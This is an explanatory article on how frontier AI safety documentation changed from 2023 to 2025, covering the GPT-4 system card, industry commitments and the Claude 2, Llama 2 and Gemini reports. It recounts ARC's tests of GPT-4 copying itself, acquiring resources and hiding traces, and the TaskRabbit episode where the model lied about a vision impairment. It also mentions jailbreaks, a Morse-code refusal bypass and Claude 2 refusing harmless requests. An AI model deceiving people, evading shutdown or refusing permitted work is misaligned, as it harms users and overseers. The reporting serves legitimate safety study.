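# How Frontier AI Developers' Safety Documentation Changed from 2023 to 2025

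## What safety documents are and what makes publishing them a norm

Companies usually publish a document about a new AI model's risks around the time they release the model. The document, most often called a system card or model card, describes what the model can do, how the company's staff and outside experts looked for dangers, and what protections the company added before release.

These documents draw the most attention when they cover a frontier model, a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available when it is released. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about toxic chemicals, so the developer can't list or test every use in advance. The release can also be gradual, which can make it a matter of judgement when a model came out and whether its safety document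 was on time. OpenAI first opened DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, to about 400 people, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) says that a month into the preview, the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list.

Readers of these documents want different things, and one document probably can't serve them all. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026) lists users looking for limits, policymakers and campaigners looking for claims they can assess, researchers comparing test methods, journalists who need something to cite, and business customers who want reassurance. Researchers at Berkeley told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that long cards were important but did not meet the needs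 of users or affected people (NTIA, *AI System Disclosures*, 2024).

### The documents around one imaginary release

Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model, Larkspur 2, and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Well before the launch, Larkspur publishes a **safety framework**, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework might promise that if a model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, Larkspur would withhold the model until it had filters to stop such requests. The policy applies to every model the company builds.

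A **model card** describes one model's intended uses, test results and limits. Larkspur's would give the version and date, list drafting and coding as intended uses, and warn against using the model for medical diagnosis. It might also show that the model answers 90% of test questions correctly in English and 71% in Swahili. It would contain little or nothing about the chatbot's filters.

Those belong in the **system card**, a release document that also covers what surrounds the model, such as usage policies, filters and monitoring. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) defines a model as the trained algorithm, and a system as one or more models together with the data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces that make them usable. Larkspur's system card might report that testers got usable nerve-agent instructions from the bare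 model in 30 of 100 attempts and from the finished chatbot in one. Readers need both figures, because the first overstates the danger from an ordinary chatbot user and the second understates what a thief who stole the model would have. Larkspur would then explain why it thought the remaining risk acceptable under its framework. Real developers also make this connection to their frameworks. Samadi describes how OpenAI rated GPT-4o against its framework's risk categories, and how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safeguards standard than Claude Sonnet 4.

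Larkspur's researchers may also write a **technical report**, a paper-like account of the model's training and performance, with benchmark tables and perhaps something on architecture. It may or may not include safety results. Four months later, the company gives version 2.1 the ability to operate a web browser. It issues an **addendum** instead of a new card, a supplement of maybe six pages on whether a hostile website can hijack the model. The reader must go back to the original card for everything else, without knowing whether its nerve-agent results still hold for the new version.

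In practice, companies use the labels loosely, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Samadi observes that Google tends to publish "model cards" that contain a good deal about system safety. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as the equivalent of system cards and finds no standard structure or format across the industry.

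### The forms before GPT-4

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers mostly at Google, proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. The researchers were concerned that a model can perform worse for some groups than for others, and that a single accuracy figure hides this. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The core of the proposed card was therefore a set of results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and race.

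The proposal had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model has a single job, so its intended use is easy to describe. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary techniques.

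Model cards appeared at a conference in January 2019. Three years later, Meta objected that a model rarely works alone. The company might use the same image classifier to catch rule-breaking posts or to recommend posts, with quite different effects on people. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype system card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, sets out the design: a diagram of all the components, links to a model card for each model, and a step-by-step walk through one example input. Meta had 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram by June 2023, according to its *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). They were meant for ordinary users who wondered why they were seeing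 a particular post.

Procope and colleagues also foresaw two problems that later release documents would share. Developers keep retraining and replacing models, so a card goes out of date unless someone updates it by hand. A detailed card can also help an attacker, so they suggested giving different readers different levels of detail.

OpenAI used the same name for a document with a different purpose. Its DALL·E 2 system card of April 2022, headed "Risks and Limitations", described what might go wrong and what the company had done about it. Vox reported that OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers that February to "red team" the system, or deliberately attack it to find flaws. They advised the company to limit the first release to trusted users, and it did. The card showed gender and racial bias in the pictures DALL·E 2 produced for prompts such as "lawyer" and "flight attendant". OpenAI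 also acknowledged that demonstrating the technology might lead others to invest more in similar tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the model card paper and Meta's announcement of system cards, and OpenAI credits both ideas as inspiration in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023). Mitchell's group had asked for whom a model works badly, and Meta had asked how a product reaches its results. OpenAI mainly asked what a hostile or careless person could do with the system, and that question dominates frontier documents from GPT-4 onward.

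### Four senses of "norm"

People often call publishing these documents a norm, which can mean that developers regularly do it, are expected to do it, have pledged to do it, or are legally required to do it. People arguing about whether the norm "held" in 2025 tend to switch between these meanings, so it helps to look at the evidence for each.

OpenAI was publishing safety documents before the industry pledged to do so. Its DALL·E 2 card came out fifteen months before the first industry-wide promise, and its GPT-4 card four months before. In 2022, Vox described model cards as a good new norm that developers had adopted voluntarily, but pointed out that the field had no repeatable standards for measuring or reducing the risks. Two years later, NTIA found much the same. Developers commonly cited the Mitchell proposal as their pattern, but the contents of their documents varied enormously. Meta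 itemised the training data of its first LLaMA model source by source, then described the data for LLaMA 2 in one general phrase. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method. NTIA objected that a reader of such documents can't tell whether a company is hiding something or doesn't know it. By 2023, the leading developers had a fairly settled practice of publishing some safety documentation, but no agreement on what it should include.

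Expectations are harder to date because outsiders hold them and nobody signs them. The most telling evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote in a comment to NTIA that it was "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information" about a system's impacts, use policies, access controls and monitoring. A developer that says this has accepted that outsiders may fairly complain when the information is missing, whether or not it has promised to provide it.

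The pledges began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted (covering dangerous capabilities as far as the company can responsibly disclose them), important limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, now including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, reaffirmed the general promise to report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*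 (AGORA, 2024), they also committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to explaining what part outsiders play in their risk assessments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The 2023 commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a literal reading a company whose model only matched the frontier did not have to publish a report. The Seoul definition also covers models that match the most advanced ones. Neither text sets a length, format or deadline for the reports. The preamble to the White House commitments comes closest to setting a deadline, because it describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them and includes publishing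 the test results in that duty. A company that published three weeks after release could argue that it had kept its commitment, though critics would have a stronger argument that it had violated the spirit of the commitment.

Google tested this in the spring of 2025 by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called the omission an apparent violation of the company's promises and thought the model almost certainly fell within the scope of the 2023 pledge. Google did not argue that it owed no report; a spokesperson told them one was "forthcoming". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said companies should keep their pledges and lawmakers should now write requirements that companies could not shirk. The omission was newsworthy because the expectation of a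 report had not ended with the pledge. This single episode can't rule out that repeated breaches would weaken the expectation over the years.

Legal requirements came last, beginning with the European Union's AI Act in 2025 and California's SB 53 in 2026. The companies had intended their 2023 commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
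|---|---|
| January 2019 | Mitchell and colleagues present the model card proposal at a conference in Atlanta |
| February 2022 | Meta publishes its first system card, for Instagram feed ranking |
| April 2022 | OpenAI previews DALL·E 2 with a system card about its risks |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a technical report and a system card |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
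| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o system card, with ratings under its safety framework |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
| May 2025 | Anthropic publishes the Claude 4 system card and releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
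| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |

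## The GPT-4 system card as the first template

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published a safety document, the *GPT-4 System Card*, with it. The company also included the card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, after the appendix. The card is 60 pages long. The main text takes up 29 pages, and the rest contains references, grading instructions and full-length versions of the examples. The current text differs slightly from the launch version. It includes an undated passage about DALL·E 3, which came out that autumn, thanking an engineer who noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted an image request in Morse code after refusing it in English.

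The GPT-4 system card has about seventeen pages on the risks OpenAI observed and seven on what it did about them. It doesn't cover GPT-4's ability to read images or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) by customers. OpenAI covered images later in 2023 in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, which again describes expert testing and then mitigations.

### The twelve risk areas

OpenAI sorts the risks under twelve headings, and warns that they overlap and aren't an ideal classification.

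| Risk area | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | GPT-4 invents facts less often than GPT-3.5, but more convincingly |
| Harmful content | An early version gave advice on self-harm and on planning attacks |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | The model reinforces stereotypes; some versions hedged on whether women should be allowed to vote |
| Disinformation and influence operations | It can rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor |
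| Weapons proliferation | It shortens research into public but hard-to-find information |
| Privacy | It could help someone identify a private individual when combined with outside data |
| Cybersecurity | It drafts realistic phishing emails but is poor at building exploits |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Early versions were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources |
| Interactions with other systems | With chemistry tools attached, it found purchasable substitutes for a drug |
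| Economic impacts | It may affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal services |
| Acceleration | Forecasters expected a later, quieter launch to slow the race between developers |
| Overreliance | Users may trust the model more because it sounds cautious |

The evidence under these headings varies widely. The hallucination section reports measurements, the economic section relies mostly on other people's studies and OpenAI's own expectations, and much of the rest comes from experts trying things out. In the chemistry test, for instance, one expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and tools for modifying compounds and checking whether they were on sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the expert found alternatives and tried to buy one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the expert's home. OpenAI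 couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made a mistake. A single purchase is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to estimate how often suppliers would make such mistakes.

The section on acceleration is the oddest by later standards, because in it OpenAI published evidence against its own launch date. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between AI companies and lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how different launch plans would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, but it did not wait six more, and it did not explain how it had weighed the forecasts.

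### Fifty experts and two versions of the model

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. It worked with more than 50, over twice as many as for DALL·E 2, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. The acknowledgements name 41 people and state that taking part does not mean endorsing OpenAI's release plans.

The GPT-4 system card acknowledges that most of the red teamers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that many had advanced degrees or industry experience. OpenAI thought its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. A different group might have probed the model's politics differently, or looked for dangers outside the card's twelve risk areas.

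The card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI trained "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures, and trained "GPT-4-launch" further to be helpful and harmless. The card leaves out the raw model because the experts found it hard to use. The early version gives some idea of what the model can do, and the launch version of what an ordinary user would get. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered suggestions and the launch version refused.

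In some of the pairs, the launch version still gave a harmful answer. A tester asked for a way to write "I hate Jews" that Twitter would not remove. The early version suggested euphemisms, and the launch version wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. Both versions also wrote programs that score people's attractiveness by gender, and the full examples show that both programs added points for race.

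OpenAI chose these pairs and describes them as "cherry picked", so they don't show how much the safeguards achieved overall. Most of its safety statistics compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of sentence openings, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of its heavier safeguards. The result on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, comes closer because it compares GPT-4 with an earlier version. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 60%.

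### Measuring false answers and weapons advice

OpenAI measured two kinds of hallucination. In closed-domain hallucination, the model adds something that isn't in a text the user supplied, such as a made-up detail in an article summary. In open-domain hallucination, the model states a falsehood about the world without any source text. GPT-4-launch scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

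For closed-domain errors, OpenAI had human graders and GPT-4 itself judge the answers. For open-domain errors, it collected real material that someone had flagged as false, worked out the correct facts where it could, and compared the model's answers with those facts.

The gains are probably real, but their size is hard to interpret. The card gives the differences without the underlying scores or the number of questions, so a 19-point gain could mean a rise from 40% to 59% or from 75% to 94%. OpenAI also used flagged answers from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 against open-domain errors, and does not explain how it kept the training material separate from the test material. Better scores also may not mean less harm, because OpenAI points out that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model improves and people stop checking it.

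To assess weapons risks, OpenAI's red teamers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find scattered public information and explain it to a non-expert. It expected individuals and groups without formal scientific training to benefit most.

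The comparison with search engines was a good idea, since a dangerous answer matters less if anyone can easily find it online. But the card does not give the number of questions, the number of testers or a table of times. The testers found that the model's answers were often too vague to use and that longer answers contained more errors. They also could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI adds that building a weapon takes more than information, and that the exercise did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

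### The Alignment Research Center's test

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC tested whether the model could survive and spread without human help. It wrote a simple program that let GPT-4 run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included sending a phishing message to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was already using.

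ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune these versions and never gave it the one it released. The released model could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and OpenAI acknowledges that these changes bear on the factors that had limited the earlier versions. It writes that a reliable judgment of GPT-4-launch would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. In the card's more reassuring overview, OpenAI concludes that "the current model" is probably not yet capable of autonomous replication, without mentioning that ARC had not tested that model. An undated web page by the evaluation team, now METR, calls the work experimental and states that the team had not yet completed an authoritative evaluation of any model.

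One episode became far more famous than the result. In the card's short version, GPT-4 asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is, and replies that it has a vision impairment. The worker then sends the answer.

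ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a full account of the episode, in which the researchers played a larger part than the system card suggests. They told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen.

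The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing this to a copy of itself, which would not have worked. A researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and, when a second appeared, asked whether it was a robot. The model lied and got the solution, but by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run.

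The episode is a fairly good example of deception because nobody told the model to claim a disability, though the fake name may have nudged it that way. It is weak evidence of autonomy, since the researchers came up with the plan to hire someone, one of them helped the model when it got stuck, and the last login failed. ARC's team allowed such help because it was exploring abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time. Its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), was stricter. It tested four agents on twelve tasks, and humans stepped in only to get past refusals.

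Later measurements suggest that ARC's negative finding was right, despite its limited access. METR now estimates how long tasks would take a human programmer and tests which ones a model can finish. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could finish tasks that take about 12 hours. If a model had been near the borderline, testing a weaker version could have given the wrong answer.

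### Safeguards and their admitted weaknesses

OpenAI's main safety method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce answers that this second model scored highly. The resulting model refused some harmless requests and accepted some harmful ones. OpenAI therefore added a grader, a copy of GPT-4 that used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to be harmful and answering prompts known to be safe.

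Outside the model, OpenAI relied on usage policies, automatic detection of misuse and human reviewers. It could warn, suspend or ban a user who kept asking for forbidden material.

OpenAI calls the card "not comprehensive" and says the safeguards are brittle in some cases. It designed and tested them mostly in English and from an American point of view. It also warns that harmful abilities remain latent in the model and that fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour, although it left customers' fine-tuning out of the card. The card prints two working jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards, and OpenAI labels one of them among the most effective ways to break the model at the time. Procope and colleagues had feared that this sort of detail would help attackers.

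### What the technical report withheld

OpenAI was much less open about how it had made GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI explicitly withheld further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. The report also covers how accurately OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth or less of the computing power. Its graphs show that the prediction worked, but they express computing power relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI used.

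The report gives two reasons for the secrecy, competition and safety. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that for Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, the main reason in March 2023 was to keep rivals from copying the company's work quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. The safety argument is still more than an excuse, because easier copying could also intensify the race that worried OpenAI in the card.

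Critics mostly targeted the company's name. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, joked that it was time to "call it shut" on OpenAI, and in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023) he objected above all to the lack of information about training data. VentureBeat reported that David Picard, a researcher in Paris, complained that the technical report contained no technical information.

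*Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske et al., 2024) assessed the two documents as a journal's reviewers would. Its twelve reviewers, from medicine, law, computer science and other fields, praised the card's breadth and the effort behind it, but noted that the source files of early drafts showed large cuts to the sections on toxic content. They also argued that nobody outside OpenAI could properly assess the model's biases without knowing what data it was trained on and who had rated its answers. This is the best argument against treating safety detail and technical detail as separate matters, because readers can judge the weapons test without knowing GPT-4's size but can't trace a bias to its source without the data.

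*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) measured the imbalance by scoring ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed, using one flagship model per company.

| Subject | GPT-4 | Meta's Llama 2 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 100% | 60% | 62% |
| Risks | 57% | 57% | 24% |
| Mitigations | 60% | 60% | 26% |
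| Data | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Data labour | 14% | 29% | 17% |
| Compute | 14% | 57% | 17% |

OpenAI disclosed more than twice the average about risks and mitigations, but no more than the average about data, labour and compute. Meta matched OpenAI on risks and mitigations and disclosed more about how it built its model. This suggests that a company could report on safety without keeping technical details secret, although people sometimes describe OpenAI's approach as offering safety information in return for technical secrecy. The index records whether a company disclosed something, so it can't show how good a test was. Bommasani and colleagues also found that no developer, OpenAI included, had offered an outside assessment of whether its safeguards worked, although ARC had tested what GPT-4 could do.

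OpenAI had promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish, but the public learned little more. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scoring sheet from the next edition of the index, still gave the company zero for disclosing the size of its training data and quoted the same sentence from the report as the reason.

### What lasted and what faded

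External red teaming, comparisons of a model with and without safeguards, and tests of dangerous abilities became regular parts of frontier developers' safety documents. Four months after the GPT-4 system card, companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to report on much the same subjects. It is hard to say how far developers were imitating the card and how far they were responding to the same questions.

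The autonomy test was an especially lasting part of the template. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on similar tasks in 2024, including loading an open-source language model, but ran 100 trials and reported a 0% success rate. According to its list of publications, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026, as it moved from testing models to checking developers' arguments about them. OpenAI's secrecy also lasted, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the company's disclosures after GPT-4 as a scattered mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

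Economic impacts and acceleration did not last as standard headings, though companies still discuss both elsewhere. Both are hard to cover in a document about one model. A tester can measure how often GPT-4 gives dangerous instructions, but its effects on wages or competitors' plans appear months later and depend on what everyone else does. The acceleration section also raised the question of whether to launch at all, which a company might prefer to avoid.

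The card contains no rule for answering that question. OpenAI writes in the conclusion that a developer needs assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but it never defines the threshold or names a result that would have stopped the release. According to Kahn, Sutskever's defence was that the model was flawed, "but how flawed?", and that OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough. Without a stated threshold, a reader in March 2023 could accept every finding in the card and still have no way to check that judgement.

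## The first reports from Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2023

Three of OpenAI's main competitors also published safety information with the flagship models they released in 2023. Google launched PaLM 2 in May with a technical report that included tests for toxic language and bias. Anthropic and Meta followed in July with Claude 2 and Llama 2. In December, Google replaced PaLM 2 as its flagship with Gemini 1.0, the only one of the four models released after the White House commitments.

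The developers read one another's documents. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team cites the PaLM 2, Claude and GPT-4 reports as earlier exercises in finding a model's risks. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed OpenAI in testing Meta's model on prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. But the companies disclosed very different amounts about weapons, hacking and outside testing.

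### Claude 2

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 and published a model card for it. The only safety figure in the launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), is that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. This figure came from an internal test in which an automated grader scored answers to a large set of harmful prompts, and staff regularly checked the results by hand. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so harmful answers might have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

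The card was more specific. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reports that Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet, and counted four of the responses as harmful, a rate of about 1.2%. That is a good result against known attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. Gizmodo's reporter found that Claude 2 would not write a poem or a news article, and noted Anthropic's caveat that refusals might explain some of the model's improvement on bias. TIME described mixed results on lying and harmful content and a slight reduction in bias. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that the company had made several versions of Claude 2 and picked the one that best met its needs. Scores for the rejected versions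 would have shown how much safety or usefulness Anthropic gave up in making that choice.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post published fifteen days after the release, described the company's weapons-related testing. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that protects the public product. They found that models at the time could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all of them.

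Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing quickly, and that the danger might become real within two or three years. It found that automatic filters and changes in training reduced harmful output, and had already added both to its public model.

This is a franker warning than anything in the GPT-4 card's weapons section, but it is even harder to check. Anthropic didn't name the model, so readers can't be sure how far the findings apply to Claude 2. The experts had helped develop quantitative tests, but Anthropic published no scores from them. It considered the details too sensitive and briefed governments and other AI companies instead. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but it is less obvious how a summary score would help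 anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also said that comparing a model with a search engine was an important experiment to run repeatedly. OpenAI had already published its conclusions from a rough version of that experiment.

The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had also tested Claude for autonomy. METR lists an update on the center's evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023, almost four months before Claude 2 came out, so the evaluators must have used an earlier model or an early version of Claude 2.

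### The Claude 2.1 appendix

In *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when its latest model card was for Claude 2, Anthropic promised model cards "as part of all future model releases". Its next release was Claude 2.1, an improved version of Claude 2. Anthropic published a two-page supplement for it, *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, rather than a new model card.

Anthropic's reason was that Claude 2.1 was "not a new base model". A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can repeat this second stage and sell the result as a new version without repeating the first.

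The appendix covers what changed in Claude 2.1, which could take in about 150,000 words at once, twice as much as customers could previously use. Anthropic tested how well the model recalled information from different parts of a long document. It also asked the model 150 factual questions, many of them very hard, and scored wrong answers differently from answers that admitted uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2 to say that it didn't know. When answering from a document, it gave 30% fewer incorrect answers. The appendix has no new results on harmful prompts, bias or weapons. Anthropic wrote that the model was similar to Claude 2 in most other respects.

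This approach is defensible because a full card for every small update would mostly repeat the last one, and readers would struggle to find what was new. Earlier findings about what a model knows should also largely carry over, since it gets most of its knowledge of chemistry or biology from its base training.

But the base model doesn't fully determine how the finished model behaves, as the differences between GPT-4's early and launch versions had shown. Further fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, and developers can find out which only by testing it again. Anthropic may well have run such tests on Claude 2.1, but readers of the appendix had to take the similarity on trust.

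Anthropic later applied the precedent to a much bigger change. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and coding. Anthropic again issued a supplement instead of a new card, though this one included safety results. The *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* called the model "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". This was a looser reason than a shared base model, because whether two models belong to the same family depends partly on what the company names them. The *Claude 3 Model Card* records another addendum in October 2024, for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

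### Llama 2

Meta published the Llama 2 paper with the model in July 2023 and included a model card in the appendix. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the model and run it on their own computers, so Meta couldn't rely on filtering conversations or suspending accounts, as OpenAI could. Meta gave developers a Responsible Use Guide and sample safety code, and told them to do their own safety testing and tuning for each application.

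Meta gave more numbers on harmful content than Anthropic or Google did at launch. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, fine-tuning cut the share of toxic responses on a standard test from 24.6% to 0.01%. Meta also wrote about 2,000 hostile prompts and had three people rate each answer for safety violations. Llama 2 did as well as or better than the other models tested, including ChatGPT. However, Touvron and colleagues warn that the raters' content standards probably favoured Meta's model.

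More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors. Some were experts in areas such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found that early versions often produced forbidden material if the request came as a song or story, or in "positive, progressive, and empowering" language. All the exercises targeted English output, though some prompts used other languages.

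Meta measured progress by how much work it took to make the model misbehave:

violations per person per hour = prompts that produced a violating answer ÷ (number of testers × hours each spent)

For the 7B model, the smallest, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming and retraining. At 1.8, a tester finds a violation about every 33 minutes. At 0.45, it takes about two hours and 13 minutes. Ten testers working for eight hours would find around 144 violations in the first version and 36 in the last. (Meta calls the measure "robustness", which is confusing because a lower number means a more robust model.)

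The measure's advantage over a fixed list of prompts like Anthropic's 328 is that human testers adapt to each refusal, as an attacker would, so the result gives some idea of the effort an attack takes. Meta also found that each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. This is weaker evidence because Meta had used data from those exercises in training, so the model could have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

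The hourly rate still depends heavily on who is testing. A later team with less skill or fewer fresh ideas would find fewer violations even if the model were no safer. The rate also counts bad financial advice the same as help with a serious crime. Even at 0.45 violations an hour, a person testing for 40 hours would get about 18 violating answers. Meta gave no figure for the 70B model, the largest and most capable one it released.

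Meta tested whether the Llama 2 models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It reported that the findings were "marginal" and that it had mitigated them, but it didn't give the number of tests, describe an example or name the experts. Mitigation is also less reliable for a downloadable model, because users can fine-tune it again and weaken its refusals. In its biosecurity post the same month, Anthropic warned that people might extract dangerous abilities from openly available models once the base models were capable enough. Llama 2 probably wasn't that capable, since it scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4.

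Meta held back a 34B model it had also trained because there was not enough time to red-team it.

Meta also gave an explicit reason for releasing the other models. Touvron and colleagues argue that open models let more people find and fix flaws, spread expertise beyond the big technology companies, and save small businesses the cost of training their own. Nearly all of these real benefits would apply equally to a more dangerous model. The argument explains why Meta prefers open release in general, but it includes no test result that showed Llama 2 was safe enough to release, or that would have led Meta to withhold it.

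### Gemini 1.0

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) said the middle size, Pro, would start running in Google's Bard chatbot that day, in more than 170 countries and territories. Google would release the largest, Ultra, in early 2024, after finishing safety checks that included red teaming by outside parties. Pichai and Hassabis also said Gemini had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far.

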